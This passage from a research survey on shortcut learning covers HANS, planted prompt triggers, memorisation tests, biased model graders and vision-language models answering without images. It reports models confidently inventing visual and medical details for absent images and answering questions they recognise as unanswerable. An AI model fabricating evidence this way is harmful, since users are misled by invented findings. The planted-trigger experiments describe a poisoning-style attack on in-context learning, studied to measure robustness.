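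These experiments show that a network can learn the better rule even when a shortcut has no exceptions in one task, if other parts of the training data favour the better rule. They do not refute the theorem on gradient starvation, because they fall outside its conditions. Qin and colleagues attribute the delay to competition between the parts of the data that favour each rule. When one kind of data dominated, networks learned the rule it favoured without a gradual transition.

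### Shared words in place of structure

A model that can identify the subject of a sentence may still not use that ability when another task offers an easier cue. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). They suspected that models relied on three heuristics, each of which predicts that the premise implies the hypothesis if the hypothesis meets a simple condition.

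| Heuristic | Condition | Example where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | All its words occur in the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | It is an unbroken string of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | It is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept" |

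The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of lexical overlap. All three work well on MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs. Lexical overlap gives the right answer for 2,158 pairs and the wrong one for 261, so it is right for 89% of the pairs it applies to. The other two are right for about 95%. Even the exceptions give a model little reason to learn structure, because in 133 of the 261 the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, and a model can handle these with a second shortcut based on words such as "not".

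McCoy and colleagues built a conflict test called HANS, short for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems. It has 10,000 premise-hypothesis pairs for each heuristic, and the heuristic gives the right answer for half of them. They trained four models on MNLI. One ignored word order, one read the words in sequence, one used each sentence's grammatical structure, and one was BERT, a pretrained transformer. When the hypothesis followed from the premise, accuracy was between 93% and 100%. The last three columns of the table show accuracy when it did not follow, where guessing would give 50%.

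| Model | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA, no word order | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM, word sequence | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN, grammatical structure | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

The difficulty of the sentences cannot explain this pattern. Crowd workers found HANS harder than MNLI, averaging 76% accuracy on HANS, but they did about equally well whether the hypothesis followed (75%) or not (77%). Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS.

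BERT scored 39% on pairs such as "the actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "the actor saw the doctor", but 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object. Yet Goldberg had found that the same version of BERT was good at subject-verb agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues conclude that BERT probably had the necessary information but did not learn from MNLI how that information applies to inference.

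An experiment with extra training data supports this. The researchers added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS, about 8% of the size of MNLI. BERT then scored 100% on all parts of HANS, and its accuracy on MNLI barely changed. Some of the improvement came from familiarity with the sentence patterns. When the added data contained passive premises only in pairs where the hypothesis did not follow, BERT learned a new shortcut and rejected every passive pair where the hypothesis did follow. On a separate set of comparisons with reordered words, the added examples raised accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences where the hypothesis did not follow, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

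BERT is an old model, but its failure is easy to reproduce. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI after ordinary training and 9.5% on the lexical-overlap pairs in HANS where the hypothesis did not follow. The HANS score varied by almost ten points either way, so two training runs with similar MNLI scores can differ considerably in how much they rely on shared words. This result applies to a small model fine-tuned on MNLI, and much larger models that answer from a prompt need to be tested separately.

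## Do large language models still rely on surface cues?

BERT failed on HANS after fine-tuning on MNLI, where sentence pairs that shared many words were usually labeled "entailment". A large language model can do the same task without fine-tuning, from an instruction alone or with a few worked examples in the prompt. If it still follows a surface cue, it may have learned the cue in pretraining or later training, or picked it up from the prompt. It may also answer a well-known benchmark question correctly without using a cue, if it saw the question and its answer during training.

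A single accuracy figure cannot separate these explanations, but they predict different results when the test changes.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Shortcut learned in training | The model follows the cue on newly written items, with no examples or hints in the prompt |
| Cue picked up from the prompt | The effect disappears when the hint is gone or the examples change |
| Recall of a test item | The advantage disappears on new items, even if they contain the same cues |

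### Cues picked up from the prompt

Worked examples in a prompt don't change a model's parameters, so researchers can vary the examples to see what the model takes from them. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) had models classify reviews as positive or negative. They added a trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut", to prompt examples with one label, then to test reviews with the other label. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy were lost by four sizes of OPT, an openly released family of language models.

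| Model | Accuracy, film reviews | Loss, trigger word | Loss, trigger sentence | Loss, trigger sentence, product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 90.1% | 5.8 | 21.8 | 49.8 |
| OPT-2.7B | 86.1% | 0.8 | 27.4 | 58.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 93.5% | 8.5 | 23.6 | 49.2 |
| OPT-13B | 96.0% | 20.6 | 33.7 | 34.6 |

The trigger did little harm by itself, changing accuracy by less than five points when it appeared only in the prompt examples. The models had evidently linked it to the label, and including it in one of eight examples was enough to cause a large loss of accuracy.

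Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on such cues. Their results on film reviews support this, but on product reviews the largest model lost the fewest points when the trigger was a sentence. They also compared two sizes of GPT-2. With the trigger sentence, the larger one lost 48 points on the same film reviews and the smaller one lost only 4, but the smaller one did no better than guessing even without the trigger. On product reviews, the losses were much closer, at 50 and 43 points.

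Ordinary examples in a prompt can mislead a model too. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, 2024) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the lexical-overlap pairs from HANS in which the premise does not imply the hypothesis. It got 83.8% right without examples, 38.7% with three examples from MNLI, and 90.3% with examples from the shortcut tests. The model and the questions stayed the same, so the examples must have caused the difference.

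The same logic applies to single answers. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) classifies a chain of reasoning as a shortcut if the model answers correctly with a hint in the prompt and incorrectly without it. But one pair of answers can differ by chance, so repeated sampling makes the test more reliable.

### Six shortcuts without examples

Yuan and colleagues also tested models with only an instruction. Three of the six shortcuts they studied are the HANS heuristics. The table shows accuracy when the hypothesis did not follow from the premise, first for direct answers and then for answers given after step-by-step reasoning.

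| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% → 100% | 74% → 61% | 80% → 94% |
| Gemini-Pro | 98% → 95% | 49% → 56% | 47% → 59% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 40% → 46% | 46% → 42% | 25% → 34% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 42% → 75% | 6% → 57% | 1% → 42% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 41% → 70% | 54% → 45% | 35% → 25% |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 89% → 96% | 48% → 76% | 40% → 69% |
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 97% → 99% | 40% → 58% | 11% → 72% |

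GPT-4 did far better than BERT had. Reasoning usually helped, but not always. In one case, Gemini-Pro was given the sentence "the manager near the professor recommended the bankers". Its written steps repeated the subsequence error by treating "the professor recommended the bankers" as a restatement of that sentence.

Yuan and colleagues report that larger LLaMA2 models rely more on shortcuts when they answer directly. Their results don't show a steady trend when the prompt contains no examples, since the 13B model did worst on two of the three heuristics and the 70B model did best. The trend is clear with three MNLI examples in the prompt, where accuracy on the subsequence pairs fell from 59.5% for the 7B model to 12.4% for the 13B model and 3.1% for the 70B model.

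A model could also fail these tests by answering "entailment" to everything, without relying on shared words. ChatGLM3-6B may have done this when its prompt included examples, since it scored 0% on all three sets and only 35.6% on ordinary MNLI pairs, where guessing gives 33%. LLaMA2-Chat-70B scored 57.8% on the ordinary pairs with the same kind of prompt, so a constant answer cannot explain its failures.

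The other three shortcuts are negation, position and style. Adding an irrelevant true statement such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis cut GPT-4's accuracy from 85.6% to 54.3%, and the model predicted "contradiction" more often. Repeating phrases such as "and red is red" cut accuracy to 67.4%, and rewriting the premises in biblical English cut it to 70.0%. The last figure is the hardest to interpret because a program rewrote the premises and may have changed some meanings.

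### Sentence patterns tied to subject areas

Models can also associate a sentence's grammatical pattern with a topic. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) describe a pattern as a sequence of parts of speech. In one of their examples, a model answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has a similar pattern but no meaning.

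To control the link between pattern and topic, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples built from facts in Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own sentence pattern. They then changed the wording, or used a pattern that belonged to another subject. These are the results for the 13B model with instruction training:

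| Wording | Usual pattern | Pattern from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

The smaller models also lost 41 to 51 points when the familiar wording came from another subject. Antonyms did not lower accuracy when the sentence kept its usual pattern, so the model relied little on the sentence's meaning. But accuracy collapsed with random words, so the sequence of parts of speech alone was not enough to produce the answer.

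The experiment's design also made the pattern a useful cue. Shaib and colleagues deliberately kept the sentences vague, writing, for example, that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. Such wording doesn't specify which fact to supply, so the pattern was the main clue to whether the answer should be a country or a genre. The experiment shows that models can learn this kind of link, but not that they rely on it over a clearly worded question.

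Shaib and colleagues then tested existing models on classifying the sentiment of short texts. They called a pattern "in-domain" if the model already answered an item correctly with it, and "cross-domain" if the model failed with it. When they replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy was 85% with in-domain patterns and 48% with cross-domain ones, and GPT-4o's was 69% and 36%. Because of how the patterns were defined, any model sensitive to wording would show a gap. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o results speculative because they could not confirm that it had trained on these prompts.

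### Shortcuts or memorised test items?

Language models can often label MNLI pairs correctly even after someone deletes every noun. They may recognise the damaged item from training, or they may use cues that survive the deletion, such as "not" in a hypothesis that contradicts its premise. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, separated these explanations with eight large language models. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survives:

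R = 100 × (accuracy on damaged items − chance) / (accuracy on intact items − chance).

Qwen3.8-27B, for instance, scored 88.9% on intact MNLI and 68.5% without nouns. Chance is 33.3%, so R is 63%.

The comparison set was ANLI, for which people were asked to write hypotheses that fooled strong models, leaving fewer easy cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also collected new items, with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, either in the style of MNLI or with instructions to avoid MNLI's best-known cues. Volunteers checked the labels. The table shows R without nouns.

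| Model | MNLI | ANLI | New items, MNLI style | New items, cues avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% | 72% | 47% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% | 75% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% | 73% | 54% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% | 54% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% | 60% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% | 53% | 49% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% | 52% | 37% |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 43% | 38% | 50% | 42% |

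None of the eight models could have memorised the new items, yet all of them kept more of their advantage on the items in MNLI style than on those without the cues. With only 168 items in MNLI style and 148 without the cues, each model's gap has a standard error of roughly eight points, so the smaller gaps mean little individually.

The reverse test gives stronger evidence. When "not" and other small words were removed, leaving only nouns and verbs, the seven models tested kept 42% to 59% on the MNLI-style items and 62% to 74% on the others. Deleting the words that carry the cues thus turned the advantage of the MNLI-style items into a disadvantage.

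Direct checks also suggest that memorisation doesn't explain the results. Text from the premises appeared in the pretraining data of OLMo 2, a predecessor of the OLMo 3 models, for 72% of the items in ANLI's first round but only 21% of MNLI items. Recalling the source text should therefore help more on ANLI, yet the models did worse there. They also performed no better on damaged items whose premises appeared in that data than on other damaged items.

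Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that models succeed on damaged MNLI items by using shortcuts in the dataset. But the models scored 93% to 98% on the intact new items, which lacked the usual cues, so they can draw the inference without them. Their success on damaged items therefore does not show that they ignore meaning when the text is intact, since a model might use "not" only when little else is left.

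Background knowledge can also look like a shortcut. Without the evidence passages, models kept 64% to 89% of their advantage over guessing on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. A simple classifier could not predict the answers from the questions alone, so the models most likely relied on background knowledge of biology.

### New questions from a familiar generator

A model can't have memorized new test questions, but a program that generates them may repeat the same patterns. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used a program called CLADDER to generate 9,866 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, along with their answers. They found, for example, that comparing the first two probabilities and checking for "increase" or "decrease" was nearly always enough to answer one common type of question.

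They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many simple decision rules, on features such as question length and whether certain phrases appear. They then compared it with GPT models on CLADDER and on CounterBench, a similar test from other researchers.

| Model | CLADDER | CounterBench |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, surface features | 86.8% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 51.9% |
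| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 93.5% | 52.1% |

Clarke and colleagues removed the background conditions and the description of what causes what from CLADDER questions, which lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by at most 4.2 points. In separate tests, they kept those parts and removed the first given probability, the second, or all of them. The models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance, although the questions no longer contained enough information to calculate the answer. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models most likely learned CLADDER's patterns from published copies of its data.

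The evidence that the models use shortcuts is stronger than the evidence about where they learned them. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether CLADDER was in the training data. The random forest's surface features carried over to CounterBench, but the GPT models scored close to chance there, so the GPT models were probably not using the same features. The prompt asked for a one-word answer, which may also partly explain why every GPT model, including those with reasoning, scored so close to 50%.

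### Nearness against an unstated requirement

In February 2026, a question spread online about whether someone should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive, but most chat models recommended walking. The short distance is an easy cue, and the core evidence is the purpose of the trip.

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven open models. They measured log p(walk) − log p(drive), which is positive when the model favours walking. For comparison, they repeated this with trips to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

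The two curves had nearly the same shape. The need for the car lowered the score by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model, but the score still rose as the destination got nearer. Nearness and the purpose of the trip thus contribute to the score separately, as in the condition for ranking reversals in emotion-cause data. In six models, nearness outweighed the need for the car at short range, and the answer changed to driving only at a distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer at every distance, but only because it had little preference for walking to begin with.

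A model can also get the car-wash question right because it has seen the viral answer or favours driving in general. Li and colleagues therefore built 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removes the hidden requirement and reverses the right choice. Selectivity is how often a model makes the choice that meets the requirement when the requirement applies, minus how often it makes that choice when the requirement doesn't apply.

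| Model | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The best models score close to the human raters, whose own score is slightly inflated because their ratings also determined which questions stayed in the test. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but in 18% of cases where a requirement no longer held, the model still applied it. Some models still have the original problem of missing requirements. GPT-5.4 made the right choice only 47% of the time when an object had to be at the destination.

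### Why results on scale and reasoning conflict

A larger model may be better at detecting both the cue and the evidence, so size alone doesn't determine which it will follow. This could explain why OPT-13B lost more accuracy than smaller models when Tang and colleagues planted a cue in film reviews, even though it was the most accurate on ordinary reviews. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's experiment, OLMo 3 32B was ten points more accurate than the 7B version on intact ANLI, but the two kept nearly the same share of their advantage on MNLI without nouns. In the car-wash test, the preference for walking didn't rise or fall steadily with size either. Comparisons between model families are harder to interpret because training data and methods differ as well as size.

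Reasoning before answering has helped more, but the gains depend on the task. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on CLADDER from 76.3% to 91.7%. The training data were presumably the same with and without reasoning, so exposure to CLADDER alone cannot explain the gain. However, reasoning might also help a model apply a learned pattern. Grok 4.7 was the only model that kept about as much of its advantage on ANLI as on MNLI, but this result is based on 400 items per task, and the model still did better on the new items in MNLI style.

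Asking for more reasoning is less effective in current models. Li and colleagues tried three prompts, including "think step by step", on GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1. Only one of the twelve combinations of prompt and model clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04. Some of these models already reason by default, so a prompt can add less.

A model trained on worked steps may not use them. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes models that learned to solve arithmetic problems in steps. The models skipped steps more often when particular numbers made the answer easy to guess.

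### Surface preferences of model graders

Developers often use one language model to decide which of two answers from other models is better. The easy cues in this task include an answer's length, tone and position in the prompt. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, changed one such cue at a time and counted how many more verdicts changed than when a judging model saw the same prompt again.

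Swapping the order of the answers changed 37 in 100 verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 in 100 for GPT-4o, two older graders. It changed at most 6 in 100 for five newer ones: Qwen3.8-27B, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, while all five newer graders were less likely to choose the better answer when it was padded. They were told to ignore length, but padding can also make an answer less clear. Emotional tone and invented citations influenced the newer graders about as much as the older ones.

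Models that return a probability for each option without writing any text rely more heavily on some surface cues. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of these models, and all eight were biased by the position of the options. Two of them, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are built on Qwen3.8-27B. A false statement that most people preferred the worse answer changed 26% and 27% of their verdicts, compared with 6% for Qwen3.8-27B itself. The experiment cannot show whether the difference comes from their extra training, the form of the request or the lack of a written explanation.

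Other tests found more position bias. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that when pairs from one set of long texts were shown in both orders, GPT-5.2 chose the same position both times for 55.6% of pairs. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that swapping two summaries affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 comparisons, and in 794 of them the model chose whichever summary came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such cases and a much weaker preference. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), graders on average favoured the first answer in all five languages tested.

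These tests use different graders and different measures. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far the share of wins for the first answer departs from one half, and reports 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. A grader whose verdicts change with the order of the answers would still score zero on this measure if it favored the first position as often as the second. The difficulty of the pairs also matters. In Lukassen and colleagues' probability-based graders, cues mostly changed verdicts that were already uncertain, except for tone and for citations on the better answer. Position may therefore matter more when two long texts are about equally good.

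A model grading answers can also be misled by a cue in its instructions. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers to their paired questions. When the instructions mentioned the hidden requirement, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in cases where the requirement no longer applied. When it was given only the question, the right answer and the response, it graded all 480 responses correctly.

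*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that models that grade answers about images favour the more informative answer, even when it is wrong. The choice of test pairs can hide this preference. The models scored above 65% when the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of pairs, but only slightly above chance when it was misleading in half.

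## Do multimodal models use the image or guess from the text?

A vision-language model takes an image and a text, usually a question, and writes an answer. In the usual design, an encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, a small connecting network adapts them, and a large language model processes them together with the question. The image is supposed to supply the core evidence, but the wording of the question, the answer options and the language model's general knowledge can also suggest an answer. The emotion-cause models in the stress test could similarly draw on more than one kind of input, and adding sound and video to the text barely changed their scores.

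### Why the text is easier to use

*MMGist* (2026) describes two ways to answer a visual question from text alone. Either the wording leaves only one plausible answer, or the language model already knows the answer. *Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from video questions. If the question is how a cookie changes after being decorated, "It becomes more colorful" is a safe choice without the video. A model can also guess without the video that a person climbing down a cliff most likely relies on a rope.

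Objects that usually occur together provide another easy cue. Zhou, Zheng and Zhao (2025) point out in *TopoPerception* that a model can infer one from the presence of the other. For example, a keyboard on a desk suggests a mouse, whether or not there is one. The keyboard is in the image, but it works as a cue only because the model has learned that keyboards and mice usually occur together.

Training may do little to correct these habits. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, calculate how much a model can lower its loss by using the image. With A for the answer, V for the image and Q for the question, the saving is

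I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V).

H(A | Q) is the lowest average cross-entropy loss a model can reach from the question alone, and H(A | Q, V) is the lowest it can reach from the question and the image. Suppose many training questions ask for the colour of a banana, and the answer is "yellow" 90% of the time and "green" otherwise. A model that ignores the image can reach a loss of 0.33, and one that reads the image perfectly can reach zero. If 99% of the bananas were yellow, reading the image would reduce the loss by only 0.06. If there were four equally common answers, it would reduce the loss by 1.39.

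Using the image lowers the loss whenever the image adds information, so in those cases a model that ignores it is not quite optimal. Ahmed and colleagues therefore also explain the neglect by how training proceeds. The language model has already trained on a lot of text, so it starts close to the best text-only answer. They argue that this leaves little gradient for learning to use the image, as in gradient starvation. They also note that ordinary training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so the loss never penalises a model for answering without a relevant image.

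Researchers noticed the problem early in work on visual question answering (VQA). Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, recount that Yash Goyal and colleagues showed in 2017 that models trained on the first large VQA dataset could answer correctly from the question alone, and made a more balanced version in response. In 2018, Aishwarya Agrawal and colleagues showed that models did badly when the links between questions and answers differed between training and testing. Researchers call a model's learned expectations about which answers go with which questions "language priors".

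### What happens when the image is missing

Recent models often answer as if they had seen an image when none was provided. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) put 200 questions about images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, without attaching the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. On medical questions, the findings they invented were skewed towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma.

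Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six benchmarks and report that four models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. That accuracy includes lucky guesses. The table uses their counts for MicroVQA, a set of five-option microscopy questions on which guessing gives 20% accuracy. The last column shows how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained without the images.

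| Model | With images | Without images | Accuracy kept | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy with images and the lowest without them, so a model can score high on a benchmark without relying heavily on the text.

To make the benchmarks fairer, Asadi and colleagues deleted every question that at least one of these three models had answered correctly without images. Only 23% to 26% of the questions in three benchmarks remained, and the ranking of the models changed on two of them. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell to 15.4%, worse than guessing. The filter itself explains part of these results. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, so the filter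 would remove about half the questions from even a flawless benchmark. It also keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues therefore use the cleaned scores only to compare the tested models, and they do not claim that models never use images.

Models can often recognise that evidence is missing when asked directly. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tested models on questions about ordinary photographs, and half of the questions could not be answered from the photograph. When given only the questions and photographs, eight open models declined just 11.4% of the unanswerable questions, and three closed models declined 16.3%. When asked whether each question was answerable, the open models recognised 78.0% of the unanswerable ones and the closed models 94.9%, but they also wrongly judged 22.8% and 31.6% of the answerable ones to be unanswerable.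 He and Chen suspect that training rewards answering so heavily that models respond even when their internal activity indicates insufficient evidence.

### Knowledge, a flawed benchmark or a shortcut?

*MMGist* found accuracies of 66.7% on AI2D (questions about diagrams) and 51.2% on MMMU (college-level questions), two popular benchmarks, when the images were removed. A model may answer correctly without the image because it already knows the fact, such as the usual height of a refrigerator, or because the benchmark is flawed and its answers follow a pattern. A model that has learned that pattern and uses it instead of the image has learned a shortcut.

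Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, separate a model's existing knowledge from patterns in the benchmark. They gave Qwen2-7B, a text-only model, the questions and options without images. They then trained it on four fifths of the test questions and answers, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every question. The model's knowledge should already help before this training, so a large improvement afterwards means that the benchmark has patterns a model can learn.

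| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, spatial questions about videos | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench, objects and depth in images | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| VideoMME, general video questions | 29.2 | 33.4 |
| MMStar, selected to require images | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU, multiple-choice questions | 34.2 | 33.6 |

The two benchmarks with the largest gains generate their questions from templates. In VSI-Bench, more than half of the answers to counting questions are "2". In CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 cases where they appear. On MMMU, training brought no gain, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without images. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge. GPT-4o might also have seen MMMU questions during its own training, which this test cannot rule out. The lack of gain on MMMU also depends somewhat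 on the scoring. The table uses the probability given to the right answer, but counting only the model's top choice gives a gain of 5.4 points.

Models can also pick up such patterns from separate training data. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so nearly all of the gain could have come without the model getting better at interpreting video. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it did better than the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

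Some scores obtained without images come from repeating one answer. On certain questions about 3D objects built from coloured blocks, removing the images barely changes accuracy. Without them, three models answered "0" to every question of one type, which was right 51% of the time, and "3" to every question of another, which was right 43% of the time. In a multiple-choice version of a different task, the third option was always correct, and one model scored 100% without images by always choosing it. This pattern is visible in the distribution of a model's answers but not in its accuracy.

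### Memory, knowledge and wording in diagrams

In *CHIMERA*, Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025) tried to measure three shortcuts separately: remembering a diagram from training, recalling facts about its subject, and exploiting the wording of the question and options. They tested 15 open models on 1,500 Wikipedia diagrams, presenting the content of each as the original diagram, as a plain graph of labelled links, and as sentences. The table shows average accuracy on four types of question.

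| Form | Recognising parts | Relations | Background knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original diagram | 80.6% | 85.8% | 87.7% | 85.7% |
| Plain graph | 76.1% | 84.2% | 88.0% | 84.6% |
| Sentences | 89.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 90.1% |

Models did about 2 points better on the original diagrams than on the plain graphs, even though the graphs should be easier to read. Chi and colleagues attribute this to a slight effect of memory. But the graphs may also have left out information, since annotators judged the facts behind them incomplete or slightly wrong for 14% to 29% of the diagrams they checked.

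Models did worst, by about 5 points, at recognising the parts of a diagram, which should be the easiest of the four tasks. Chi and colleagues conclude that recalled knowledge helped with the other three. Part of the gap is unrelated to images, because recognition questions were also the hardest when the content was given as sentences. The selection of diagrams may also have contributed. According to the paper's appendix, they discarded diagrams whose recognition question Gemini 2.0 Flash could answer without the image, but did not apply this filter to the other questions.

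The same filter strengthens the evidence for the wording shortcut. Chi and colleagues replaced the diagrams with blank images and asked only the recognition questions. Some models did nearly as well as with the diagram, even though Gemini had failed on these questions without it. Chi and colleagues estimate the overall effect at about 15%. For example, LLaMA-3.2-90B had to name the colour for the television channel ITV4 in a graph it was not shown. It reasoned that the colour would be distinct from those of the other channels and correctly chose teal. The three estimates come from different comparisons, so they are only roughly comparable.

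### Changing the question but not the image

Singla and colleagues kept the image the same and varied the question. They took 540 images and their original questions from 21 benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each image. Three drew on the original question or on simpler questions about the image, and Gemini wrote the fourth from the image alone. The table shows the accuracy of five of the eleven models they tested.

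| Model | Original question | Rewritten question | Question from image alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.3% | 46.1% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.6% | 41.7% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3% | 45.7% | 42.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2% | 20.6% | 15.9% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |

Singla and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that models rely on text, but the new questions were also harder. A language model rated the difficulty of the original questions at 2.5 on a five-point scale and that of the questions written from the image alone at 4.1. Human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the answers Gemini supplied for the hardest version. A model could fail such questions because of poor vision or poor reasoning, without any preference for text.

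Without the images, the six smaller open models scored only 1% to 9%, and no more than 9% even on the original questions, so they were using the images when they had them. *MMGist* reports a much higher score, 66.7%, for AI2D, one of the benchmarks that supplied the images. Answer options probably explain part of the difference. A score below 10% is worse than guessing among four options, so most of the questions given to the six models evidently had no short list of answers to guess from or search for hints. The tested models also differ.

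Models' poor vision shows when the text doesn't help them answer. Zhou and colleagues asked seven models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about the overall structure of artificial images, using the same question and five options each time. The models scored between 12% and 33%. Guessing at random among the three options that were ever correct would score 33%.

In other cases, the visual information reaches the language model but doesn't affect the answer. For the 3D objects made of blocks, Qwen3.5-27B gave the right number of blocks of every colour for only 3% of objects. A small classifier trained on the image vectors that the language model receives got all the counts right for 65%. After fine-tuning on 800 examples, with the image encoder unchanged, the model reached 69%. As with other shortcuts, the information was present but had low availability until the model learned to use it.

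### When the image contains the misleading cue

A model can use the image and still rely on the wrong part of it. POPE, a widely used benchmark, tests whether models can tell if a given object is in a picture. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that two models lost only about 3% of their accuracy on POPE when 75% of the image vectors were deleted at random. This suggests that many of the questions are easy, but it doesn't prove that the models barely use the image, because the remaining vectors may still contain enough information about the object or its surroundings. A question is harder when the object is absent but the rest of the scene suggests it.

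*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) introduces CueDial, a benchmark that controls how many questions are misleading. In one half, the misleading cue is the scene. For example, a picture may show two or more things that usually appear with an object, but not the object itself. In the other half, the cue is text in the image, such as a pasted sentence denying that a visible object is there. Mohammad and Younis released the answers of 40 open models and used 30 of those models to study how to choose the best one.

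Each test set has 200 questions, half with the answer "yes" and half with "no". The misleading questions all share one correct answer and make up a proportion d of the set, between 0 and 0.5. A model's expected error is

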